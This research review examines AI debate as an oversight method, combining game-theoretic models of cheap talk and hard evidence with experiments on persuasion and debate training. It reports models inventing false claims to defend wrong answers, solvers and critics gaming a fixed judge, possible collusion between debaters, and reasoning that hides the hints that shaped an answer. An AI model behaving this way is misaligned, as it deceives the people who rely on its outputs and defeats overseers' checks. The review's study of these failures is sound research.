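Training strengthens whatever influenced the verdict in earlier debates, whether sound evidence or a confident tone. Under the protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, honesty is the best strategy, so a reward for winning selects for correct claims as long as the judge evaluates the final claim correctly.

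In ordinary conversation, people stop responding to a phrase that has misled them, and it loses its use. Training may lack this safeguard, which is the hearer's half of Millikan's account. If the judge is a fixed model, its mistakes do not change how it responds, so a trick that works can keep spreading. Developers can compensate by testing the judge's accuracy and changing the judge or the rules when it falls, but they need questions whose answers they already know.

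A trick of this kind would function to persuade, while its words kept their ordinary meaning. It would depend on that meaning, since an invented citation persuades only because citations usually refer to something real. On some accounts of assertion, it also matters whether such an output still has a descriptive function.

### Human reasoning and persuasion

A persuasive function may be less of a problem than it sounds. Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why do humans reason?*, argue that human reasoning evolved mainly to produce arguments that convince other people and to evaluate other people's arguments. They use "function" much as Millikan does, to mean an effect that explains why a trait evolved and persisted. Sperber had used her framework before, in Origgi and Sperber (2000), *Evolution, communication and the proper function of language*, although that paper rejects her view of language.

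Mercier and Sperber also start from the idea that communication lasts only if it benefits both senders and receivers. Listeners guard against deception by considering how competent and well-meaning a speaker is, and by checking whether the message fits with what they already believe. These checks make it hard for a speaker to convince someone who has no reason to trust her of something true but surprising. If the listener won't take her word for it, she can start from premises the listener accepts and show that, given those premises, rejecting her conclusion would be less coherent than accepting it.

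On their account, people reach conclusions by processes they are unaware of. It is therefore normal for people's arguments to differ from the reasoning that led to their conclusions, as Barnes and Christiano noted in honest debaters.

Much of their evidence contrasts people who reason alone with people who argue. In the Wason selection task, participants see four cards showing, for example, E, K, 4 and 7, and say which ones they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. About 10% of people get this right alone, but in one set of experiments 80% did in groups. Transcripts show that most members changed their minds only after the others had thoroughly convinced them they were wrong.

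People are also poor at thinking of objections to their own views but good at finding objections to other people's. When experimenters gave mock jurors a verdict that differed from their own, nearly all of them could argue against it. Mercier and Sperber conclude that confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already thinks, is a feature of people's ability to argue for a position. The bias does limited harm when someone else is looking for flaws in the argument.

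If they are right, a debater's output can still be an argument even though training shaped the debater to win, because human arguments come from a capacity with a similar purpose. But the theory also relies on listeners who can tell good arguments from bad ones. The group results come from problems with a demonstrably correct answer, which people can recognise once somebody has explained it. Listeners' motivation also matters. In an experiment by Petty and Cacioppo, students heard arguments for introducing a compulsory exam, and the students it would affect were much more influenced by strong arguments than by weak ones.

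The theory also predicts that people will tend to make decisions that are easy to justify, even when another decision would be better. A debater that chooses its own side in order to win has the same incentive to pick the answer that is easiest to defend.

Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, accepts that reasoning may have evolved for argument but holds that people now also use it for reflective thinking and important decisions. If so, human argument may be better because people also reason to find things out, a motive that a reward for winning does not supply. Mercier and Sperber accept that reasoning has other benefits and claim only that argument is its main function.

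Critics have also suggested that the group results may arise because people try harder in company or defer to whoever seems cleverest. Mercier and Sperber reply that paying people generally fails to improve their reasoning, and that the transcripts show persuasion rather than deference. A more general worry is that evolutionary explanations are easy to invent. Mercier and Sperber concede that there can hardly be any archaeological evidence for theirs, and that skill in arguing is compatible with rival accounts, so they base their case on the pattern of strengths and weaknesses in how people reason today.

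The argument for debate depends only on the finding that one-sided advocates and competent evaluators can together reach right answers, which holds whatever reasoning evolved for. The weak point is that the evaluators of AI debates may not be competent in the relevant sense, a situation for which game theory gives an exact answer.

### Why an unchecked verdict carries no information

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. One debater has to argue for A and the other for B, and both know which answer is right. Three conditions hold:

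- Messages are free. Each debater can say anything it likes, at no cost, whatever the truth is.
- The judge cannot check the messages and has no other knowledge that bears on the answer, so the verdict depends only on what the debaters say.
- Each debater wants only to win.

Let J(a, b) be the probability that the judge rules for A after A's debater says a and B's debater says b. Any way of judging can be written as such a function. A's debater wants to maximize J and B's debater wants to minimize it, so they are playing a zero-sum game. J, the available messages and the debaters' goals do not depend on the truth, so the debaters play the same game whether A or B is right.

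If the number of possible messages is finite, von Neumann's minimax theorem says that the game has a value, v. A's debater has a way of playing, perhaps one that involves choosing at random, that wins with probability at least v against any opponent. B's debater has a way of playing that holds A's chance to at most v. When both play as well as they can, the judge rules for A with probability exactly v, whichever answer is right:

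P(ruling for A | A is right) = P(ruling for A | B is right) = v

Let p be the probability that A was right before the debate. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A was right given a ruling for A is pv / (pv + (1 − p)v), which equals p. The same holds after a ruling for B, so the verdict carries no information about whether A was right. The judge is right with probability pv + (1 − p)(1 − v). This can never exceed the larger of p and 1 − p, which is the accuracy of someone who skips the debate and picks the likelier answer.

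For example, suppose each debater can either cite a study or appeal to common sense, and the judge rules for A with these probabilities:

| | B cites a study | B appeals to common sense |
|---|---|---|
| A cites a study | 60% | 80% |
| A appeals to common sense | 40% | 60% |

Citing a study helps each debater whatever the other does. If debaters can invent studies, both will cite one, and the judge will rule for A 60% of the time whether A is right or wrong. If the two answers are equally likely to be correct at the start, the judge will be right half the time.

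The derivation assumes that the debaters are assigned sides. Debaters who choose their own sides might happen to defend the truth, but the reward gives them no incentive to do so, because any pair of strategies that is optimal when A is right is also optimal when B is right.

It also matters that the debaters have the same knowledge. Suppose each of them privately sees one of two tossed coins, A is right if the coins match, and the judge rules for A if their reports match. If both report honestly, the verdict is always correct. But lying wouldn't change either debater's chance of winning, because each expects the other's report to be heads half the time, so a reward for winning would give them no reason to be honest.

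In a related result, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* that competing debaters can settle into sending messages that add nothing to what the judge already had, whatever the judge's strategy, so competition alone doesn't guarantee improvement. They present this as a worst case and note that Kenton and colleagues and Khan and colleagues found settings in which debate was informative.

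In tests by Chen and colleagues, models had to find errors in answers that another model had written. For four of the six pairs of models, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points lower than the stronger model working alone, on a scale that counts missed errors more heavily than false alarms. The debaters often misrepresented the evidence and made overconfident claims. The researchers got better results by telling debaters to cooperate. But in their theory of cooperation, each debater aims to increase the judge's information about the right answer, and a developer could not reward that directly without already knowing the answer.

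### What makes a verdict informative

Checkable evidence changes the result because what each debater can say then depends on which side is right. Suppose the judge can look up studies, a debater who invents one loses at once, and only the side that is right has a real study to cite. When A is right, A's debater cites the study and B's debater appeals to common sense, so by the same table the judge rules for A 80% of the time. When B is right, the roles are reversed and the judge rules for A 40% of the time. If each side is equally likely to be right, the judge is now right 70% of the time, even though it weighs the debaters' messages the same way as before. A judge that sided with whoever cited a real study would always be right.

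Heckett and Conitzer (2025) give the general version in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*. In each possible state of the world, a debater's chance of winning is the value of the game played with only the arguments available in that state. If the same arguments are available in every state, the chance of winning is also the same in every state. In the eight-number game, the final look-up makes Alice's chances depend on the list.

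Lying can also carry a larger penalty than telling the truth. In the table, citing a study raises either side's chance of winning by 20 percentage points. If the penalty for inventing a study outweighs that gain, the debater who is wrong will appeal to common sense instead, and the judge will be right 70% of the time, just as when it could look everything up. If the penalty is smaller than the gain, both debaters will cite studies and the verdict will again carry no information, so a small penalty for lying may achieve nothing.

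Economists have studied such costs in human institutions. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* observes that most models of communication either let people withhold information but not lie, or let them say anything at no cost, and it examines the cases in between. Sanchirico, in *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, analyses legal proceedings in which the cost of producing evidence depends on how the person actually behaved. He finds that evidence nobody could falsify is unlikely to be the best choice for such a system, even when it is available. In AI debate, the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie rests partly on costs of this kind, and obfuscated arguments are troubling because they make a false case easy to defend.

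A debater that cares about the truth gives up something it values when it lies. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (2025) models debates as games and finds that the game changes substantially depending on whether the debaters care about truth.

Finally, suppose the judge cannot look anything up but knows enough to recognise an invented study 30% of the time, and rules for the other side when it does. In this example, a debater who is wrong still does best to invent a study. But A now wins 72% of the time when right and 42% when wrong, and the judge's accuracy rises from 50% to 65%. Accuracy rises because the judge's knowledge bears on what the debaters say, and they cannot tell in advance which inventions it will recognise. A judge who starts with a well-founded opinion may also be accurate, but not because of the debate.

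### Cheap talk and hard evidence

The economic theory of cheap talk, meaning costless messages that can't be checked, goes back to *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In its model, an informed sender advises a receiver whose interests differ somewhat from the sender's. The sender may convey some of the truth, but only by giving a range that contains it.

Suppose an engineer knows the right budget for a repair, which is equally likely to be any figure from 0 to 100, and wants the client to spend 10 more than that. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the amount spent and the amount that side wants. If the engineer named an exact figure, the client would suspect padding. The engineer can credibly convey at most whether the right budget is below or above 30. The client would then spend the average of that range, which is 15 or 65. If the right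 budget is exactly 30, the engineer wants the client to spend 40, which is midway between those two amounts, so the engineer has no reason to prefer either message. If the engineer wanted 25 or more extra, the engineer could not credibly convey anything about the right budget.

The engineer can be partly honest here because the engineer, too, wants a larger budget when the repair needs one. A debater with an assigned side needs the same verdict to win whatever the truth is, so it has no such common interest with the judge.

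With hard evidence, people can stay silent but cannot lie. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed that a sceptical audience can then learn a lot, even from one interested party. Suppose sellers can prove their cars' scores, which are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10. If buyers assumed that a silent seller's car scored the average, 5.5, sellers of cars scoring 6 or more would show their scores. The remaining cars would average 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 would show their scores too. This continues until only the seller of the worst car has nothing to gain by showing its score.

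The argument requires buyers who know that the seller has proof and who draw the right conclusion from silence. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) found that competition between informed parties is not enough, in general, to make up for a less sophisticated audience. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the need for sophistication, because one side or the other will want to reveal each important fact. Assigning AI debaters opposite sides gives them opposed interests, but it does not stop them from faking evidence, and two copies of one model may lack the same fact.

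Even when both sides have genuine evidence, a judge can learn from how much each side has available. Heckett and Conitzer imagine a politician who wants to know whether increases in the minimum wage have tended to raise or lower productivity. One economist has 32 supporting cases from history and a rival has 8, but the politician doesn't know who has more and has time to verify only a few. If each economist may submit four cases, both can, so the politician learns nothing from receiving four from each.

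The politician can instead announce an arbitrary preference, such as for countries with seven letters in their names. The economist with more cases is more likely to have one that fits. If each economist submitted one case and the politician ranked all the possible cases at random, the economist with 32 cases would hold the highest-ranked one 80% of the time. If they submitted sets of four and the politician ranked every possible set at random, that economist would win about 99.8% of the time, because they could choose from 35,960 sets while the other economist had 70.

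The politician checks every case but doesn't base the verdict on what any of them shows about wages. A country's name has nothing to do with productivity, and the winning case matters only as evidence of how many other cases that economist had. If the economists could invent cases that passed the check, both could always submit the top-ranked one, and the verdict would be no better than a coin toss.

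## What reward for persuading does to arguments

If a judge knows nothing and can't check any claims, it won't learn anything from debaters that argue only to win. Most judges can check something, so only experiments can show how much being persuasive differs from being right. Researchers have trained, selected or instructed models to persuade, and tested them both alone and against an opponent.

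### Persuaders with no opponent

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards answers for looking right to the rater. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) found that this training made models more convincing but not more correct. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* that telling models to pack their conversations with facts made them more persuasive on political issues but less accurate.

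Researchers have to choose a persuader's side to see what it does when the facts are against it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) did this in four experiments with 1,057 people, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and got about half right. Most then discussed five of the questions with an adviser instructed to argue for a particular answer. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth. The models' instructions allowed them to say false things.

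Models made false statements in 94% of conversations when defending a wrong answer and 7% when defending a right one. They made misleading statements in 68% and 5%, respectively. The figures for misleading statements are less certain, because a model classified the statements and even human coders often disagreed about what counted as misleading. Nobody had trained these models to persuade, so the figures show only what a capable model does when it has a wrong answer to defend and is allowed to make things up.

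The inventions persuaded most people. In the first experiment, the adviser always disagreed with the participant on the last question and was right half the time. It persuaded 76% of people when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants' accuracy on that question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it, although most of them had changed their minds. In the second experiment, people never learned whether their answers were right. An adviser that had argued for the wrong answer on the first four questions persuaded 89% of people on the fifth, and one that had been right every time persuaded 90%.

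Truth did help when listeners were confident. Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations in which the participant disagreed with the model and the model's record gave no clue about which of them was right. The table shows the success rates that their statistical model predicts.

| Listener's initial confidence | Model argues for the truth | Model argues for a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% |
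| 90% | 77% | 60% |

A confident listener who is right often knows something that conflicts with the false argument. But participants gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong. People also tend to ask an AI system about things they are unsure of, and the truth had almost no advantage with unsure listeners.

Some false answers were hard to defend to anyone. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9, because one more doubling takes it to full size. Models told to argue for day 5 conceded in 54% of conversations. This question accounted for almost half of all the models' concessions, while 11 of the 30 questions produced none. The starter question resembles the disputes in formal debate protocols because anyone can quickly check the decisive step.

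Some models concede when told to defend a falsehood, but this safeguard may weaken as models get better at following instructions. GPT-5 did not concede once in 702 conversations, while GPT-4.5 had conceded in 4.6% of the conversations in which it had to defend a falsehood. Both figures cover only the questions that remained after the researchers dropped those that produced the most concessions.

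### Explanations that mislead without trying to

A judge can go wrong even when nobody is trying to persuade it. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that can read images and text. Each judge saw a picture, a question about it and a proposed answer, and had to say whether the answer was correct. The questions covered medical images, charts, and scenes that tend to make models report things that aren't there. Of the 180 proposed answers, 96 were wrong and 84 were right.

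The researchers kept the picture, question and answer fixed and changed only the explanation that came with them. Depending on the condition, the judge saw no explanation, a plain justification, the step-by-step reasoning that a model had written along with the answer, or an argument built on one of 41 persuasion techniques.

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
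| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Deliberate persuasion was no more effective than a plain justification. Across the 41 techniques, how rhetorical an argument sounded did not correlate with how many wrong answers it led the judges to accept.

A judge might reject fewer wrong answers because it has become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or because it has become readier to accept any answer. Cai and colleagues separated the two with signal detection theory, a method from psychology that estimates how well someone distinguishes two kinds of case and how much evidence they require before saying yes. On average, explanations led judges to require less evidence and did not clearly change how well they distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The averages in the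 table imply that, if half of all answers were right, an accepted answer would be right 57% of the time without an explanation and about 55% with one. Judges' overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy could miss that judges had become readier to accept answers.

The judges were responding to what the explanations said. Generic filler made them slightly more likely to reject an answer, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much more likely to reject it. They seem to have followed an explanation closely enough to see that it supported the answer, but often not closely enough to notice that the picture contradicted it. A model can write a coherent explanation for almost any answer, so coherence is weak evidence that an answer is right.

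Knowing the answer only partly protected the judges from persuasive arguments. The researchers chose another 70 questions, all easy, and supplied clearly wrong answers. When the judges answered these questions themselves, they were right 93.2% of the time. They rejected 84% of the wrong answers presented without an explanation, but only 77% when a persuasive argument was included. Even for one judge that answered every question correctly, the rejection rate fell by 6.2 percentage points when the arguments were included.

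On the main set, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. Judges also rejected more wrong answers on average when told to answer the question themselves first, or to accept an answer only if they were sure, though the second instruction made at least one judge slightly worse.

### Persuasiveness is not one ability

Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, give reasons to doubt one possible reading of these experiments, that models have a general power to persuade which training could raise or lower. They ran nine published tests of persuasion on the same 15 models. The tasks included changing another model's opinion, rewriting a text to make it more persuasive, arguing for a wrong answer in a group discussion, and talking a model into giving money.

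The tests ranked the models very differently. The average rank correlation between the eight reliable tests was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Seven models came first on at least one test, and one model came first on two tests and last on another. Refusals explain part of these differences. Some models will argue honestly but decline to manipulate, so a low score can reflect unwillingness instead of inability. When the researchers left refusals out, the rankings were more similar but still differed a good deal.

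Tests of honest argument agreed moderately with one another, and most tracked general capability. Tests of manipulation did not agree with those tests or with each other. Dementaviciute and colleagues also cite a finding by Hackenburg and colleagues that larger models' advantage in political persuasion mostly disappeared after controlling for basics such as staying on topic.

Effect sizes therefore don't carry over between settings. Jones and colleagues saw confidence shift by as much as 48 percentage points, whereas comparable studies typically find shifts of 5 to 15. Their participants had little at stake in the questions and weren't paid for accuracy, and on the last question the adviser always disagreed with them. To learn what reward for persuading does to AI debaters, a developer has to measure it in debates, with the judge and kind of question the developer plans to use.

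### Stronger debaters, better verdicts

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested debates on questions about a story that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Khan and colleagues made the debaters stronger without training them, by generating several versions of a speech and keeping the one that did best with a judge. As debaters got better at winning, judges got better at finding the right answer. In consultancy, where a single model argues for one answer without an opponent, judges got worse at finding the right answer as the model got more persuasive.

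Khan and colleagues' comparison of debate with consultancy was not entirely fair. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports that the judge in that comparison agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. A less trusting judge might have done better with a lone persuader. Arnesen and colleagues therefore trained a judge whose confidence matched its accuracy, and trained a model to debate copies of itself on the same kind of reading task. Debate was the only method they tried in which making the model more skilled at its task significantly improved the judge's accuracy, according to *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024). An earlier attempt to train debaters had not shown this.

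Reading tasks suit debate because the facts of the story limit what each side can show. In experiments on these tasks, as Michael describes them, debaters can back their claims with certified quotations. A debater on the wrong side can pick misleading passages but cannot invent them, so the judge learns more about the story when both sides are better at finding passages. Economists call this hard evidence. We can infer little from these results about debates in which neither side has anything to quote.

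Both studies also measured whether the judge reached the right verdict, and the debaters could not choose which answer to defend. Rewarding a debater for winning from an assigned side can improve its advocacy, but it gives the debater no reason to choose a better answer. Michael named this as the main gap in October 2024, because the experiments had made supervisors more accurate, whereas debate is meant to make the models more accurate.

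### Training a solver against a critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) addressed that gap. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a judge model's verdicts serve as the reward. Reward hacking means earning that reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task well.

One model learns both roles in the debate. A solver works out a competition mathematics problem and defends its answer, and a critic then argues that the answer is wrong. A weaker model reads both and votes eight times on whether the solver's final answer is correct. If six votes go to the solver, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. The judge never changes during training and could solve about 66% of the problems by itself. The researchers used the answer key only to measure progress, except in one comparison run where they used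 it to set the reward.

When the researchers trained the solver without a critic, its reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver learned ways to impress the judge that had nothing to do with mathematics. By 30% of the way through training, one of these tricks appeared in about 90% of its solutions. The judge's written assessments shrank from around 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Its verdicts therefore became a less and less reliable guide to which answers were right, although the judge was the same model throughout.

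With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer, and the solver's accuracy levelled off at its peak instead of falling. The peak was only slightly higher, at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without. The run that used the answer key reached 77.3%, so the critic recovered about 45% of the accuracy the solver lost by learning from a judge instead. Kenton and colleagues ran the debate version four times and the version without a critic three times. They acknowledge that their statistics overstate the certainty of the difference, because repeated attempts at one problem tend to succeed or fail together.

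Avoiding the later fall in accuracy matters more in practice than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there. The developer sees only the reward, which keeps rising after the solver has started to get worse.

Two simpler remedies failed. When the judge compared two solutions side by side, the solver learned to exploit this setup even faster. When the solver had to write its solution in short numbered steps, which should have made it easier to check, accuracy peaked lower than without the steps and then fell quickly. In this test, dividing an argument into steps did not get the judge to check them properly, whereas a critic can direct the judge's attention to a particular step.

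### What the critic learns

The critic's speeches improved much less than the solver's answers. The critic correctly identified some steps that the solver had skipped, and the judge found these criticisms convincing. Other criticisms were quibbles about the wording of the problem. In a companion post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe many of the critic's tactics as silly and superficial attempts to convince the judge, such as emphatic claims that a solution contained a catastrophic flaw.

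One version of the critic's instructions told it to put the truth before winning and to confirm any correct solution, while another told it to make the strongest case it could against the solver. Training produced the same adversarial critic under both versions, because the critic always received whatever reward the solver did not. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did.

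The critic in the tree-program experiment was not rewarded for persuading, and its word "disagree" was good evidence of an error even if the judge read nothing else. If that reward leads a critic to object to everything, the word is no evidence of an error, and the judge has to assess the content of the objection.

The solver also learned to ignore an instruction that conflicted with its reward. When the researchers told it to give wrong answers, it did so at first, but its accuracy eventually reached about the same peak as before. This happened with and without a critic, since even a fallible judge rewards right answers more often than the crude errors the solver began with. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, because an instruction is much easier to unlearn than a trained habit.

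In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic's speeches grew longer and longer, the judge favoured length, and the critic won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy then collapsed. The researchers fixed this by setting a limit for the critic of between 50 and 150 words, depending on the run. They believe that without some such restriction, current models will usually end up exploiting the judge in debate training. But even 150 words may be too few for the critic to explain a subtle error.

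In a further test, a critic learned to recognise the truth more easily than to get a judge to accept it. The researchers used the answer key to train the critic on solutions from a fixed solver. When they rewarded it for classifying the solutions correctly, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge may have been too erratic to learn from, or may have stuck too closely to its initial judgment. A critic can therefore have a good reason for its verdict but no argument that persuades this judge.

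Models may also apply tricks to new problems more easily than they apply skill. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, what a model learned about pleasing the judge transferred to new problems better than the mathematics it learned from the answer key. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same across questions, while each problem needs its own mathematics. If so, a few exploitable questions in a training set could affect a model's answers to many others.

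### When the rebuttal matters

The critic did more damage when the judge was weaker. Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, so it could hardly solve the problems itself. The critic then relied mainly on bluffs, often misreporting what the solver had written, and these easily swayed the judge.

Letting the solver reply made a large difference. The judge's verdicts became more reliable, it paid attention to mathematical details again, and the solver became nearly as accurate as it was with the normal judge and no rebuttal. The solver can readily expose a critic that misquotes it, because the judge can reread the original text. This fits the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. But the solver's replies also became emphatic and accusatory, so the gain in accuracy did not come from more reasonable speeches.

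With the normal judge, a rebuttal brought no benefit, because one criticism was already enough to keep the verdicts informative.

### Bad verdicts can still give a useful reward

A debater can exploit the judge and still help the other debater learn. Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a model on mathematics with a weaker judge. In that experiment, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and exploited the judge more as training went on. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also reports both effects.

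A solver model can learn mathematics even when an opposing critic is fooling the judge, because training depends on how the rewards for different attempts compare. Suppose the critic is so effective that the judge accepts only 15% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. The judge rejects most correct solutions, but they still receive three times as much reward on average as wrong ones, so training favours them. If the solver finds a trick that gets its answer accepted 60% of the time, whether or not the answer is right, training will favour the trick. A critic is useful for training if it can defeat such tricks more reliably than it can defeat correct solutions.

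The same verdicts would help little in checking a single answer. At those rates, if half of the solutions were correct, 47% of the rejected solutions would be correct. Developers who want to use debate for both purposes need to measure both the solver's accuracy and the judge's, because one can improve while the other gets worse.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two experiments partly to the difficulty of the problems. In the other experiment, the model could already solve most of the problems before training, and the researchers limited how long it could reason. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, both the solver and the critic still had a lot to learn. The two experiments also used different models, so the cause remains uncertain.

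Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept bad behaviour from the critic because developers would use only the solver's first answer after training. They compare the critic to a highly motivated lawyer and say that the protocol can be working as intended even if the critic lies. On this view, only the solver's output has to be right, and the critic's speeches are there to test it. But they worry that limiting the critic to prevent exploitation may also suppress real objections.

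### Does the opponent have to learn?

Much of the benefit may come from having any critic at all. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by selecting among a model's outputs. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions and 50 criticisms of each solution. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the solver kept the solution the judge rated best out of several, and if the critic did the same with its criticisms. This let them optimize each side separately.

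The experiments used 28 questions drawn from programming problems, mathematical proofs in the proof-checking language Lean, and abstract grid puzzles. Without a critic, stricter selection on the programming problems chose solutions that the judge liked more but that were less often correct. On the puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so judging without a critic does not always lower accuracy. Adding a critic reduced the problem on the programming and proof questions, but choosing the most effective criticisms, instead of taking whatever the critic wrote, made no detectable difference to accuracy.

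A rebuttal helped with the programming problems and the puzzles but lowered accuracy on the proofs. The gains could have come from the extra text that debate involves, so the researchers compared debate with giving the solver more room to think. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but worse on the proofs.

Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in preliminary experiments, where adding a critic that didn't learn did no better than having none. The two results may be compatible, because choosing among 50 finished solutions can only turn up tricks already in them, whereas a solver in training can keep adapting until it finds what a critic that doesn't learn will miss. Arcadia Alignment likewise suggests that learning critics may start to matter only under stronger pressure. Its sample was also small, and its critic had to write its objections without working them out first.

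### Where an opponent restores the link

An opponent has worked best where one side can point to something the judge can assess, such as a passage in a story, a missing step in a calculation or a case on which a program fails. The opponent has a reason to draw the judge's attention to such evidence. Without an opponent, a persuader can lead the judge to overlook it, as the explanations did with judges who knew the answer.

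The trained debates provide less evidence about judges who can't solve the problems themselves. The normal judge in the mathematics experiment could solve two thirds of the problems and came from the same family of models as the debaters. With the weakened judge, which is closer to the situation debate is meant for, the verdicts were less reliable and the rebuttal became important. Even then, every problem had a definite answer and a solution the judge could examine.

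Nobody has yet shown that rewarding models for winning debates improves their answers to questions of judgment or open-ended research. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to tell sound reasoning from plausible reasoning on such questions. The limit on the critic's length would also be a bigger problem, because a flaw in the design of a study may take pages to explain, while a false line in a calculation can be exposed in 100 words. Allowing those extra pages would give the critic room to exploit the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose testing such tasks by training with a weak judge and measuring the results with a stronger one, which would need to resist the tricks that work on the weak judge.

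Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that, even in theory, debate gives an accurate signal only if both models try as hard as they can to win. Models that already shared a hidden aim could collude to fool the judge. Training that starts early and always rewards one side when the other fails should discourage this, but the experiments did not test models that had learned such an aim.

Even in mathematics, the experiments tied winning to a correct answer, not to correct reasoning. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and the researchers measured accuracy the same way. A solver could win with a correct answer and a faulty derivation, and a critic that exposed the fault would not have shown that the answer was wrong. The judge would then have to solve the problem itself to know who should win. After training with a critic, the solver still took shortcuts in its written solutions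 and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

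## Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

In the mathematics experiment, a solver could win with a correct answer and a faulty derivation, because the steps a model writes down need not be the ones that led it to its answer. This may not matter to a judge who only wants to know whether an argument is good. But people also read a model's reasoning to learn about the model, such as what influenced it or how it would answer a slightly different question. They can learn this only if the stated reasons helped produce the answer.

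The faithfulness of a stated reason is how closely it matches the reason that produced the answer. Its plausibility is how convincing it looks to a reader. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, consider a medical model that reaches a correct diagnosis by copying the answer from similar cases in its training data, and then explains it with textbook medicine. The explanation is plausible, and a doctor can use it to check the diagnosis, but it is unfaithful. A faithful explanation would mention the similar cases and probably convince the doctor less.

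Most experiments on faithfulness study the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. Writing it often improves the answer, so it has some use for the model apart from its effect on a reader. A debate speech comes later, and the model writes it for the judge. There is little reason to expect speeches to be more faithful than chains of thought, and some reason to expect them to be less so. Outside judges may have only the speeches, since OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their reasoning models' raw chains of thought, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*

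### Planting a hint

In the best-known test, researchers add something to the prompt that should not affect the answer, then check whether the model uses it and whether it says so. Turpin and colleagues (2023) arranged multiple-choice examples so that the correct option always had the same letter. As Barez and colleagues recount, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter on a new question, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their written reasoning never mentioned the pattern, and when it led them to a wrong answer, they justified that answer in detail.

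In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put an answer in the prompt as a hint. The models usually adopted it, often when they would otherwise have answered differently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In a separate study, Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks R1's special training in reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's rate differs by 20 points between the two studies, so no single number describes how faithful a model is.

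Lindsey and colleagues traced a model's internal computations to see how a hint affected its output. They gave the model a trigonometry problem and told it that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that included a cosine of 0.8 and ended in 4. They found that the model had worked backwards from the hint, producing 0.8 because that value would lead to 4.

A model that conceals its use of a hint is unfaithful on that question, but a model that mentions the hint may still leave out other influences. Barez and colleagues also cite a warning by Zaman and Srivastava that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. Capable models also stop being swayed by the hints, which leaves the tests with little to measure. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call this the vanishing signal problem and quote Anthropic's admission, in its documentation for Claude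 Sonnet 4.5, that it had no viable dedicated test of faithfulness.

### The route from question to answer

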